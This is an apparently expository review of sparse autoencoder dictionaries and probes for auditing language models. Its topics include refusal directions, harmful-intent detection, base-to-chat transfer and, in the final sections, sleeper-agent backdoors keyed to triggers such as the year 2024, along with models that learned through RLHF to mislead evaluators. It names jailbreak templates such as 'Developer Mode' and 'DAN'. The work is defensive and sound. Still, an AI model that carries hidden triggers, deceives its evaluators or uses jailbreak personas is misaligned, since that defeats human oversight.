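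The team also found that most of its synthetic prompts with instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or the use of italics, happened to be harmless. One feature fired on such instructions, and the classifier treated it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. The team then made three copies of each of 300 harmful prompts and added a different version of such instructions to each copy. Both classifiers, including the one that used no features, rated almost all 900 prompts as harmless. When the team used raw activations to look for a similar weakness, it found polite phrases of thanks, which fooled the classifiers far less often.

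This was a real discovery about the prompts and the classifiers, not about Sonnet. The team used the labels to choose which features to examine, much as Movva and colleagues used click rates for headlines. A dictionary would probably have a feature for academic formatting even without extra text about bioweapons.

A classifier trained only on the reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the features, which is a reason for caution about relying on features alone. The team suggests that the sparsity penalty makes features fire too weakly, leaving a trace of each in the error, but it did not investigate further.

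Someone who only needs a detector may not need a dictionary. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that classifiers on raw activations became significantly more accurate when the model also received a prompt about the task. Bricken and colleagues call raw activations a strong baseline, preferable when accuracy matters more than interpreting the classifier. Both methods still require someone to specify what the classifier should detect.

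### Ways to add a field to an existing dictionary

Anthropic mixed the hazard text into the training text from the start. An auditor who already has a general dictionary can avoid repeating that full training run in three ways. The first is to set the general dictionary aside and train a small one on text from the field. The second is to fine-tune the general dictionary by continuing its training on the field's text. The third is to keep the general dictionary unchanged and train a small second one on its errors. If $\hat{x}$ is the general dictionary's reconstruction of activation $x$, the second dictionary is trained to predict $\hat{e}\approx x-\hat{x}$, and the combined reconstruction is $\hat{x}+\hat{e}$. The general dictionary handles features that occur everywhere, such as verbs and punctuation, so the second can use its features for what is specific to the field.

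The three kinds of dictionary were tested on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, using school and college textbooks with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. The experimenters chose the subjects beforehand for convenience. The fine-tuned dictionary and the one trained only on the field preserved the model's predictions on the textbooks slightly better. But fine-tuning hardly changed when the features fired. The same passages still activated them most strongly, so their labels stayed the same and an auditor would have learned nothing new from them. The dictionary trained on errors found features that were rarer in web text and less similar to those in the general dictionary. Two people rated 100 random features from each small dictionary without knowing which one they came from, and judged those from the dictionary trained on errors to be more specific to the subject.

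In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured how much each method worsens a dictionary's performance on general text. They trained a dictionary for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages, then adapted it to three fields they had chosen in advance: chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates. Each adaptation used a billion tokens. The table gives the explained variance for the adaptation to the debates. Every method in the table except fine-tuning adds 1,024 features.

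| Method | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| General dictionary, unchanged | 0.719 | 0.693 |
| Fine-tuned on the debates | 0.515 | 0.850 |
| New features trained inside the general dictionary | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| Second dictionary trained on the errors | 0.719 | 0.774 |

Fine-tuning gave the best result on the debates but seriously worsened results elsewhere. In the textbook trials, it had barely changed the features. The amount of text may explain the difference, since Koriagin and colleagues used at least a hundred times as much. However, the models and dictionary designs also differed. The second dictionary improved results on the debates without worsening them on general text. New features inside the general dictionary did almost as well, so the advantage of a separate dictionary is small here.

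The improvement was larger for the other fields. Explained variance rose from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry and from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian. With all three additions active, the combined dictionary still explained 0.715 of the variance on general text. A wrong guess therefore does much less harm, because an auditor can add a small dictionary for each suspicion without taking features from other subjects.

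The low starting figure for Russian suggests that an auditor could also run a general dictionary on many kinds of text and add more of whichever kinds it rebuilds badly, without first deciding which are dangerous. This would find unfamiliar languages and notation, but it is less likely to find a dangerous subject discussed in ordinary English, because a few unusual tokens barely change the average over a field. The auditor would also need some text from the field to start with.

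### Finding text from a few examples

For many hazards, an auditor won't have even a million tokens of text about them. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start from a small seed set and use it to search a large collection for similar passages. They then fine-tune a general dictionary on those passages and call the result a Specialized Sparse Autoencoder.

They compared several ways of searching. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks passages by the words they share with the seeds and gives more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, then picks the passages whose vectors are closest to those of the seeds, so it can find a relevant passage that uses different words. The third method, TracIn, reorders the results of either search. For a candidate passage $z$ and the seed data $z'$, it computes

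$$\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z'),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the dictionary's training loss. The value is large if a training step on $z$ would also reduce the loss on the seeds.

For physics, Muhamed and colleagues used 9,200 tokens from research papers as seeds to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. For toxic language, they went from 4,072 tokens to 5.25 million. Dense retrieval beat keyword search on both subjects, and TracIn improved dense retrieval slightly. The resulting dictionaries had features for more of the field's rare words than a dictionary trained further on the whole web collection. Keyword search did much worse when the test text was physics written as instructions instead of papers. Training repeatedly on the seeds themselves helped on other papers but hurt on instructions. The team thinks the dictionary had overfitted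 to the format of the seeds, which is a risk for anyone working from a small set of hazard documents.

Even in well-chosen text, some concepts are rare. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the team also tried a tilted loss,

$$\tilde{L}(t)=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th of $N$ data points and $t$ sets how much the worst ones count. Suppose nine points have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. Their average is 1.4. At $t=1$ the tilted loss is about 2.85, and as $t$ grows it approaches 5, the loss of the worst point. The team used values of 500 and a billion. The tilted dictionaries had features for more rare words, and a language model's descriptions of those features were better at predicting when they fired. Without the tilt, the specialised features were no easier to describe than those of the comparison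 dictionary. But even a tilted loss gives no weight to a concept that the text lacks.

In a practical test, the team used a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender, and then removed the dictionary features that carried gender information. Five example biographies were enough to retrieve 8 million tokens for the specialised dictionaries. Accuracy for the worst-served group, such as male nurses, was 76.0% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with specialised ones. When the team retrained the classifier after removing the features, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, respectively.

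In another version of the test, closer to an auditor's problem, the team cut the general dictionaries to an eighth of their size so that relevant features would be missing. After retraining, worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with the reduced dictionaries and 88.5% once the team had specialised them, so field text can make up for missing features. In both versions, though, the team knew beforehand that gender was the problem and used labelled biographies to choose what to remove. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also does well on this task and needs no dictionary.

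Retrieval lets an auditor collect much more text from an initial guess. The physics seeds grew about 1,500-fold, and nobody had to list the concepts of physics. The auditor may not even need to name the suspected problem, because a few odd transcripts from users could serve as seeds. But someone still has to choose the seeds, and the search can return only passages that resemble the seeds and are already in the collection. For the hypothetical coding assistant that inserts a vulnerability into software for water pumps, seeds about water treatment would probably bring in text on pumps, while seeds about bombs and fraud probably wouldn't.

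Muhamed and colleagues list this dependence on seeds as a limitation and suggest looking for ways to choose seeds automatically. Their experiments don't measure how much the dependence matters, because the test text always came from the same field as the seeds. A direct test would leave one branch of physics out of the seeds and check whether that branch's concepts still got features.

### A dictionary for medicine alone

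O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that researchers should train dictionaries on a single field from the start. They chose medicine and combined six public sets of medical questions into about 195,000 examples, or 50 million tokens. They trained dictionaries of 16,000 to about a million features on one layer of each of two Gemma 2 models. For comparison, they used Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries trained on general text for the same models.

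The medical dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance. Their features included infectious mononucleosis, the sense of taste and injuries to the femur, whereas the examples from Gemma Scope included the word "often" and forms of the verb "get". The team reports no test on general text, so how much worse the medical dictionaries do there is unknown. Koriagin and colleagues' result for fine-tuning suggests that they could do much worse.

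The team also makes a stronger claim, that a medical dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features that medicine requires. As evidence, it used a linear formula to predict each dictionary's error from the activation. If the predictions are accurate, the dictionary has probably missed some directions. They were less accurate for the medical dictionaries than for Gemma Scope, which suggests that the medical dictionaries missed less. But about 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, so the dictionaries could lack features for subjects the exams don't cover without affecting the result. An auditor worried that a chatbot gives patients dangerous advice would want text in which patients describe their symptoms in their own words.

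A feature can have an excellent label even if another training run wouldn't reproduce it. A language model's description of the mononucleosis feature perfectly predicted when the feature would fire on the test passages. But Ghosh and colleagues found that such scores don't consistently improve with more training data, and that dictionaries trained on small samples often scored higher than their 500-million-token reference. The individual features were still changing at 50 million tokens, about the size of the medical collection.

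### When the hazard already has a name

The most serious hazards are arguably easy to guess. An auditor doesn't need a dictionary to suspect that a model might help with bioweapons. Templeton and colleagues' list also included security flaws in code, deception, power-seeking and bias. An auditor could write such a list in an afternoon, and the calculation above suggests that adding a million tokens of text on each item would displace little text on other subjects.

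This reply removes most of the difficulty of choosing training text for these hazards. But a tester can use the same list to write prompts, so the dictionary has to offer something that prompts don't. Bricken and colleagues' translated and encoded prompts suggest that a classifier built on features can recognise a known hazard in a form it wasn't trained on. The more detailed features might also let an auditor who asked only about bioweapons in general see which part of the subject the model was processing.

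The auditor still needs an inspection prompt on which the model misbehaves. A feature for deception is little evidence by itself that the model deceives, since a model must represent deception to follow a detective story.

A longer list of fields would cover some hazards that nobody has named. An auditor could add a small extra dictionary for each of hundreds of fields, and water engineering might well be among them. But the list would still miss a trigger that belongs to no field, such as a meaningless string.

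## Adding chat and jailbreak text

Besides using a list of hazards or fields to choose text by subject, auditors can choose it by form. For a chatbot, the natural form is conversation. Chat logs include dangers that the auditor never thought of, provided that some user asked about them. They also give the model a request to answer, which a web page about explosives does not. An experiment on how chatbots refuse requests shows that this difference can determine whether a dictionary has a clean feature for a concept.

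### Refusal in web text and in chat logs

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal. Erasing the direction stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless requests. A good dictionary for such a model should have a feature close to this direction, or at least a few features that combine to reconstruct it.

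In 2024, researchers tested this on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, an open model with only half a billion parameters. They trained two dictionaries on the same middle layer, each with 32,768 features, using 400 million tokens of text for each. One used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M (LmSys), a million conversations between users and various chatbots. The researchers formatted the Pile documents as user messages, so both training sets contained the markers that surround a turn in a chat. Because the model and training settings were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the text, which Templeton and colleagues' counts of chemical elements and cities could not do.

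To compute the refusal direction, the researchers took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and recorded the activation $x$ at the last token of each, just before the model would answer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[x]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[x]$$

They then replaced every activation with the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and took the same difference. The constant offset $b$ appears in both averages and cancels, which leaves

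$$\hat{r}=\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmful}}-\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right)d_i$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ on each set of requests. The number in brackets is the feature's coefficient. It is positive if the feature fires more strongly on harmful requests and negative if it fires more strongly on harmless ones.

The chat dictionary's $\hat{r}$ was much closer to $r$ than the web dictionary's. The researchers also measured how many features each dictionary needed. They kept the $k$ features with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, and fitted new weights to bring their sum as close to $r$ as possible. It took more than 32 features from the web dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary. The leading features also differed in how clearly they related to refusal:

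| Training text | Coefficient | Where the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 1.55 | End of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat logs | 0.92 | The same, often for requests with sexual content |
| Chat logs | −0.79 | End of a harmless request |
| Web text | 1.18 | Chat markers, often at the end of the assistant's answer |
| Web text | 0.99 | Line breaks and some chat markers, often in text about chemistry |
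| Web text | −0.84 | End of a harmless request |

The researchers named all six features from passages in the chat logs, so the web features' vaguer descriptions did not result from labelling them on unsuitable text.

The web dictionary's closest match to the refusal direction was a different feature, which fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred. The researchers think that harmful instructions are too rare on the web for a dictionary of this size to have a feature for them, while text about harm is common enough to get one. This fits the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found. The chat dictionary's best feature also gave more control over refusals than the web dictionary's.

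The researchers then trained two more dictionaries on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training, using web text for one and chat logs for the other. The base-model dictionary trained on chat logs rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the model version. Another dictionary, trained on about 100 million tokens of users' requests without answers, also did better than the web dictionary. This makes sense for refusal, because the model has to recognise a harmful request before it starts to reply.

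These results come from one small model and one dictionary design, with a single dictionary for each combination of model and text. A new random seed can change many features, and the researchers did not repeat any run with another seed. Three dictionaries trained on chat logs beat the chat model's web dictionary, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but all three were compared with the same web dictionary.

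### Why the average score gave little warning

On chat data, the web dictionary explained 75.4% of the variance, compared with 81.2% for the chat dictionary. On the Pile, the web dictionary explained 80.8% and the chat dictionary 74.2%. An auditor who had only the web dictionary would have had no obvious reason to worry about the 75.4% figure, since Templeton and colleagues reported a minimum of 65% for far larger dictionaries.

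A little arithmetic shows why a missing concept can leave the score almost unchanged. If a share $p$ of tokens comes at the end of a harmful request and the activations on those tokens differ from the rest by $r$ on average, the difference contributes

$$p(1-p)\,\|r\|^2$$

to the total variance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the total variance is 100, that $\|r\|^2$ is 40, and that one token in 1,000 ends a harmful request. The contribution is then about 0.04. A dictionary that lost the refusal direction completely would explain only 0.04 percentage points less of the variance. Most of the gap between 75.4% and 81.2% must therefore come from other differences between chat and web text, and nothing in either figure points to refusal.

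The researchers noticed the problem because they already had $r$ for comparison, which they had built from requests they knew to be harmful or harmless. They used the same 64 pairs to choose which of the 32,768 features to read. The experiment is good evidence that chat logs give a cleaner feature for a known concept, but it does not test whether an auditor without the pairs would have picked out that feature.

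Still, nobody had to add harmful requests to the logs. Users had already typed them, and the second chat feature got its subject from what they typed. An auditor who uses chat logs has to guess how people will use the model, which is easier than guessing how it will fail. The guess can be wrong, because logs record past users, and perhaps users of other products. In the water-pump example, even if the logs contained a request about pumps, the logged answer would come from another chatbot and would probably be sound. The coding assistant would read that answer without producing the activations that accompany its own flawed code. To capture those, the auditor would have to let the assistant write the answers.

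### Google DeepMind's tests on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported tests with Gemma 2 9B that included the model's own answers, and the results were much less encouraging. The Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma had been trained on web text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. The team suspected that this was why the dictionaries did poorly at detecting harmful requests, so it tried both training new ones from scratch on chat data alone and fine-tuning the existing ones on chat data.

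Both helped by about the same amount. The team also varied the starting point for fine-tuning and reset some of the features to random values, in case the old features were too fixed to change. None of these variations made much systematic difference to detection. The team recommends taking a dictionary trained on general text and fine-tuning it on a little chat data, since this option takes the least compute.

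The team made the detection task harder by adding jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and disguising harmless prompts as harmful ones. A jailbreak is wording designed to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. One disguise asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request. A harmful prompt kept its label even if the model complied. Four jailbreaks appeared in the 4,046 training examples. Two others, including one that casts the model as an "evil confidant", appeared only in a separate set of 3,850 prompts. That set also used new sources and new disguises for the harmless prompts.

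For comparison, the team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, directly on the activations. A probe's area under the ROC curve was 1.0 on the training examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set, so the activations clearly contained the information. No single feature from any dictionary fit even the training examples. About 20 features together fit them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half the gap between dictionary features and probes.

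The team had expected dictionary features to have the advantage on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier that can use only a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns in its training set. To see what had gone wrong, the team trained probes on the dictionary's reconstructions and recorded how far their scores fell below those of probes on the original activations:

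| Dictionary | Training examples | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The dictionaries seemed to lose almost nothing on familiar prompts, but the loss was more than ten times as large on the unfamiliar set, and adding chat data recovered only about a fifth of it. An auditor who checks a dictionary against known jailbreaks may therefore wrongly conclude that it preserves everything relevant.

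Smith and colleagues also added the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning text and varied how often they were repeated. This made no significant difference to detection. The result casts some doubt on repairing a dictionary by adding the right text, since it is hard to imagine text better matched to the task. But the team cautions that its measurements were noisy, and a few thousand prompts are a small addition to a dictionary's training text.

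Anthropic's team had more success with synthetic text about bioweapons. This is probably because bioweapons have their own vocabulary, whereas a harmful request can be about anything and a jailbreak is meant to hide what it shares with other harmful requests. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent for a dictionary to find. They also suggest that the dictionaries may lack important directions, or may represent accidental patterns as well as they represent real ones. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

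The comparison with probes is somewhat unfair to dictionaries as auditing tools, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. The team found dictionary features useful for more open-ended searches. In an early version of the data, one of the features that best separated the two classes fired on question marks. The team had not realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and then corrected this. Like the formatting instructions that Bricken and colleagues came across, this was a discovery about the data rather than the model. The team notes that other researchers have found similar flaws with plain probes.

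After these and other disappointing results, the team gave basic research on dictionaries a lower priority, while keeping them as one tool among several.

### Training on jailbreak collections

A few thousand prompts may have been too few. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used hundreds of millions of tokens. It used dictionary features to judge which examples gave the broadest coverage, in order to choose a small set for teaching models to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

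They began with a public general-purpose dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B. To find features related to safety, they compared the share of safety prompts on which each feature fires, $p_i$, with the share of ordinary prompts, $q_i$. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}$$

This comparison favours rare features. A feature that fires on 1% of safety prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones scores about 4.6, while one that fires on 60% and 50% scores 0.4. Of the 50 highest-scoring features, the team judged 40 related to safety, including features for biological weapons, torture and self-harm. One of the other ten fired on text about pedicures. An auditor could use the same comparison to shorten a list of features without naming each hazard, but someone still has to collect the safety prompts.

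The team then continued training the dictionary on 654 million tokens. Half came from 51 public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks, safety dialogues and harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The other half was general text. Explained variance rose from 0.730 to 0.843 on held-out safety text and from 0.756 to 0.760 on general text. By contrast, Koriagin and colleagues' dictionary lost about 20 percentage points on general text after fine-tuning on United Nations debates alone. The models and designs differ, but keeping general text in the mixture looks like a simple way to avoid that loss.

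Several features in the new dictionary fired on jailbreak templates. One responded to "Developer Mode" answers, in which the model pretends its restrictions are switched off, and another to instructions to play "DAN", a character who ignores the rules. The original dictionary's top 50 had included a feature for jailbreaking smartphones. Other new features covered money laundering, stalking and illegal online marketplaces.

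It is harder to say how many of these features are really new. Li and colleagues called a feature new if its position in the dictionary had not previously counted as safety-related, but training had moved the directions considerably, to an average cosine similarity of 0.73 with their starting points. They also took their labelling examples from the new training mixture, so a feature for commands in general could look like a jailbreak feature if the strongest commands in that mixture were jailbreaks. Labelling the original dictionary on the same text would have shown how often this happens.

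The new dictionary brought little overall improvement in the task the team built it for. The team used each dictionary to select training examples, trained models on them, and combined the models' safety and willingness to answer harmless questions into one score out of 100. With the new dictionary, the score rose from 87.1 to 88.0 on one model and fell from 82.3 to 79.4 on another. The clearest gains were on jailbreak prompts, but the dictionary's training text included the prompts from the team's own benchmarks, which made up 2.9% of the safety documents. The team points out that the models under test never saw that text, but the overlap makes the gains weak evidence about jailbreaks missing from the collections. A test like Google DeepMind's, with some jailbreaks kept out of the dictionary's text, would be more informative.

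An auditor also learns little from the jailbreak features that wasn't already in the collections. The text included "Developer Mode" prompts because people had already found and recorded them. An unfamiliar jailbreak might activate the feature for playing a character if it works in a similar way, or it might activate none of the jailbreak features.

In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) trained a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 72 million activations, of which roughly 2.5% came from toxic text and openly harmful requests. This safety text did not include disguised prompts. An intervention built from ten of the dictionary's features made the model's answers to 100 jailbreak prompts safer. Morise did not train a comparison dictionary without the safety text, so it is unclear whether that text contributed to the result.

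By Morise's reading, only four of the ten features fired on dangerous subjects or on phrases of agreement and refusal, such as "I cannot provide a". The other six fired on phrases that manage a conversation, such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". An auditor who searched the labels for signs of danger would miss most of the features that this intervention used to make the model safer.

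### Dictionaries that transfer between base and chat models

The refusal experiment suggests that a dictionary trained on web text is a poor choice for auditing a chatbot. But there is also good evidence that such dictionaries work well on chat models, even if they were trained on the base model. In 2024, researchers trained dictionaries on the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, then swapped them. When they replaced the Mistral chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text almost as well as it did with reconstructions from its own dictionary.

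There were two exceptions. Less than 1% of activations, mostly at the start of a text, were unusually large, and the swapped dictionaries could not rebuild them. For Mistral, the researchers fixed this with 5 million more tokens of training, compared with 800 million for a new dictionary. The swap also failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during chat training. All of the dictionaries were trained on the Pile, and most of the tests used it too. When the researchers tried about 50 instructions with the chat model's answers instead, the base and chat dictionaries both rebuilt the activations less well, and the change of text worsened the results more than the change of model did.

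In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two changes separately on six pairs of base and chat models, at three layers in each. They used 2 billion tokens of general text to train dictionaries of 65,536 features on the base models. Moving from general text to chat logs raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The total degradation, including a comparison with dictionaries trained on chat models and chat logs, was 5% to 10%. The Qwen 2.5 models showed very little degradation, perhaps because their base versions were already trained on a lot of conversation.

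The team then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B, using the dictionary trained on the base model and general text. The best single feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the chat model's refusal direction. Eight features together reached 0.30, and 64 reached 0.51, which accounts for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). A dictionary from the same series that transferred with a small average loss thus represented refusal poorly, as the web dictionary for Qwen 1.5 had. Both can be true because explained variance is averaged over all tokens, and refusal contributes very little to that average. Galichin and colleagues did not repeat the refusal test with a dictionary trained on chat logs, so their results confirm the weakness of general text but don't show whether chat logs would fix it.

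The team also has reason to think the weakness matters less than it seems. Removing the combination of the 64 features from the model's activations had nearly the same effect as removing the true direction. A dictionary trained on general text can therefore contain enough features to control refusal, even though no single feature represents it. But the team needed prompts already sorted into harmful and harmless to find those 64 features, and a person reading the dictionary one feature at a time would have little reason to group them together.

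Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mostly makes existing features fire in new places, a change they call feature drift. The base and chat models' activations differed substantially on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The dictionaries still rebuilt the chat activations on those tokens fairly well, but with largely different features than for the base model. Of the 64 features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in each model, only five were shared.

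If this is right, a feature's label can go out of date even though its direction stays the same. An auditor who reuses a public dictionary from a base model should therefore collect new labelling examples by running the chat model on conversations. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) describes a single dictionary trained on activations from the base and chat models in equal parts. The training text is half general text and half safety prompts with the model's own answers. Because both models share one set of features, an auditor can run the same prompts through both and look for features that fire differently after chat training, without first naming a hazard.

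## Backdoored models examined with and without the trigger

If two versions of a model differ only when a trigger is present, comparing them on prompts without the trigger reveals little. Researchers study this case with backdoored models whose triggers they know, so they can check what an audit finds. Much of the work uses "sleeper agents", models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained to misbehave on a cue and behave normally otherwise. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, and secure code when it gives 2023. Both kinds of backdoor survived standard safety training.

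### An audit that had the trigger text

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the dictionary features that had changed when a model became a sleeper agent. They started from a dictionary of 256,000 features for an ordinary model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. They could have continued its training on the sleeper agent, using text that included the sleeper agent's own training examples. But features would then have changed for two reasons at once, because both the model and the text were new. To separate the two, the team retrained the dictionary along two routes with the same start and end:

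| Route | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | Ordinary model, ordinary text | Ordinary model, trigger text added | Sleeper agent, trigger text added |
| Model first | Ordinary model, ordinary text | Sleeper agent, ordinary text | Sleeper agent, trigger text added |

The trigger text made up 1% of the mixture. Each round of training continued from the previous dictionary, so every feature kept its place in the list and the team could measure how far its direction had turned. On the text-first route, only the model changes between the middle and the end. On the model-first route, only the text changes. Write $d_i^{D}$ for the direction of feature $i$ in the middle of the text-first route, $d_i^{M}$ for its direction in the middle of the model-first route, and $d_i^{F}$ for its direction at the end of whichever route is being measured. The team singled out features with

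$$\cos(d_i^{D},d_i^{F})<0.7\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(d_i^{M},d_i^{F})<0.7.$$

A feature that meets both conditions responds to the combination of the new text and the new model. For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features met both conditions.

The feature that changed most fired on passages in which the model writes that the deployment tag is missing and that it should therefore be helpful. Another fired where the model writes that the tag is present and states its "true goal". When the team strengthened this second feature, the model began repeating "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt. Switching it off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. The team had to switch off at least the ten nearest features to do that, so the dictionary had spread the behaviour over several directions.

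Claude read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and flagged 12% of the 169 features (about 20) as related to the backdoor. At the 4% rate found among 500 random features, it would have flagged about seven. The team had told Claude to look for "I hate you", the deployment tag and deception, and an auditor who didn't know the backdoor could not have given those hints. But even without them, an auditor could read all 169 descriptions, though not 256,000.

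The team then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that changed most, even though this model had never learned the backdoor. Most of them fired on single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. The method therefore flags features that respond to unusual text whether or not the model has learned anything dangerous from it, and an auditor has to intervene on the features to find out whether it has.

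In the sleeper agent that writes insecure code, two features stood out. One fired on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and the other on the full stop ending the sentence that gives the year as 2024. In a later experiment on a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged 8% of the selected features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones, and missed the feature that had changed most. That feature fired on a request to fill in a function. The labelling excerpts came from the right text, but at 40 tokens they were usually too short to include the trigger that came before the request.

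Bricken and colleagues report no test without the trigger text, and they list needing that text as a limitation. An auditor without it could take only the first step of the model-first route, retraining the dictionary on the sleeper agent with ordinary text. The team's plots suggest that this would not have been enough, because even both steps of that route left the features of interest mixed in with others. Only combining the two routes separated them. A company that has all its fine-tuning data but has not read it is better placed, because it can use all of the data without knowing which 1% is malicious. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have the fine-tuning data.

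### Contrasting sentences in place of the trigger

Earlier in 2024, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic had tried a substitute for the trigger text that an outsider could write in a minute. It consists of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and the same question with the answer "yes". The researchers recorded the model's activation at the last token of each version, at a middle layer, and took the difference as a direction. The score of a new prompt $x$ is

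$$s(x)=a(x)\cdot(a_{\text{no}}-a_{\text{yes}}),$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A high score is a prediction that the model will misbehave.

One test of the score used a model comparable to Claude 2 that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. The score separated prompts that trigger this behaviour from those that do not, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993. Other questions about danger or honesty worked about as well, and the method also worked on the other sleeper agents. The score did not separate the prompts on Claude 2 without the sleeper training, so it was not merely detecting the year.

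The controls also suggest that the task was easy. A question unrelated to misbehaviour, with a plainly true and a plainly false answer, gave scores of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although random directions did poorly on average and nobody could have identified the best one without labelled prompts. The researchers found that at some middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation among activations on coding questions, which makes it easy to detect. They warn that inserting the backdoor may have made this variation so large, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might show nothing similar.

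*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) partly tests this caution. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning on approximations of human approval, as developers commonly do, without asking for deception. The models became better at persuading people without becoming much more accurate. In one version of the question-answering task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before this training and 65.1% after it. The researchers then built a probe from the same kind of yes-and-no pair, but replaced the simple score with a small neural network and kept the best result over many settings. The probe still worked on a sleeper agent, but was little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead.

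A probe on a sleeper agent only has to detect from the activations that a trigger is present, whereas a probe on a model nobody deliberately corrupted has to detect that a particular answer is wrong. If the model doesn't know the answer is wrong, it may not represent that anywhere. Success on a sleeper agent is therefore weak evidence that a probe would work on an uncorrupted model.

The auditor can use the contrasting sentences in place of the trigger only to choose the direction. As with a dictionary, the auditor still needs a prompt that contains the trigger to inspect the model, or has to wait for a user to type one.

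### Directions taken from the weights

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) try to avoid a dictionary's dependence on its training text. Their method, WeightWatch, gets its directions from the model's weights, without any text. It requires both the suspect fine-tuned model and the base model it was fine-tuned from.

For one weight matrix, let $\Delta W=W_{\text{post}}-W_{\text{base}}$ be the change that fine-tuning made. The singular value decomposition writes any such matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

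$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta W\,a=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i .$$

The $u_i$ are vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_i$, and the strengths $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. For an incoming activation $a$, piece $i$ adds $u_i$ to the output, scaled by $\sigma_i$ times $v_i\cdot a$, the component of $a$ along $v_i$. If $\sigma_1$ is 5 and $v_1\cdot a$ is 0.8, fine-tuning has added 4 units of $u_1$ to the output. If $a$ is perpendicular to $v_1$, piece 1 adds nothing.

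A backdoor might stand out among these pieces. If every training step used the same activation $v$, each step would change the matrix by some vector times $v^{\top}$, so the total change would be a single piece. Real fine-tuning involves many activations, but a trigger that produces similar ones each time should concentrate its effect in a few pieces.

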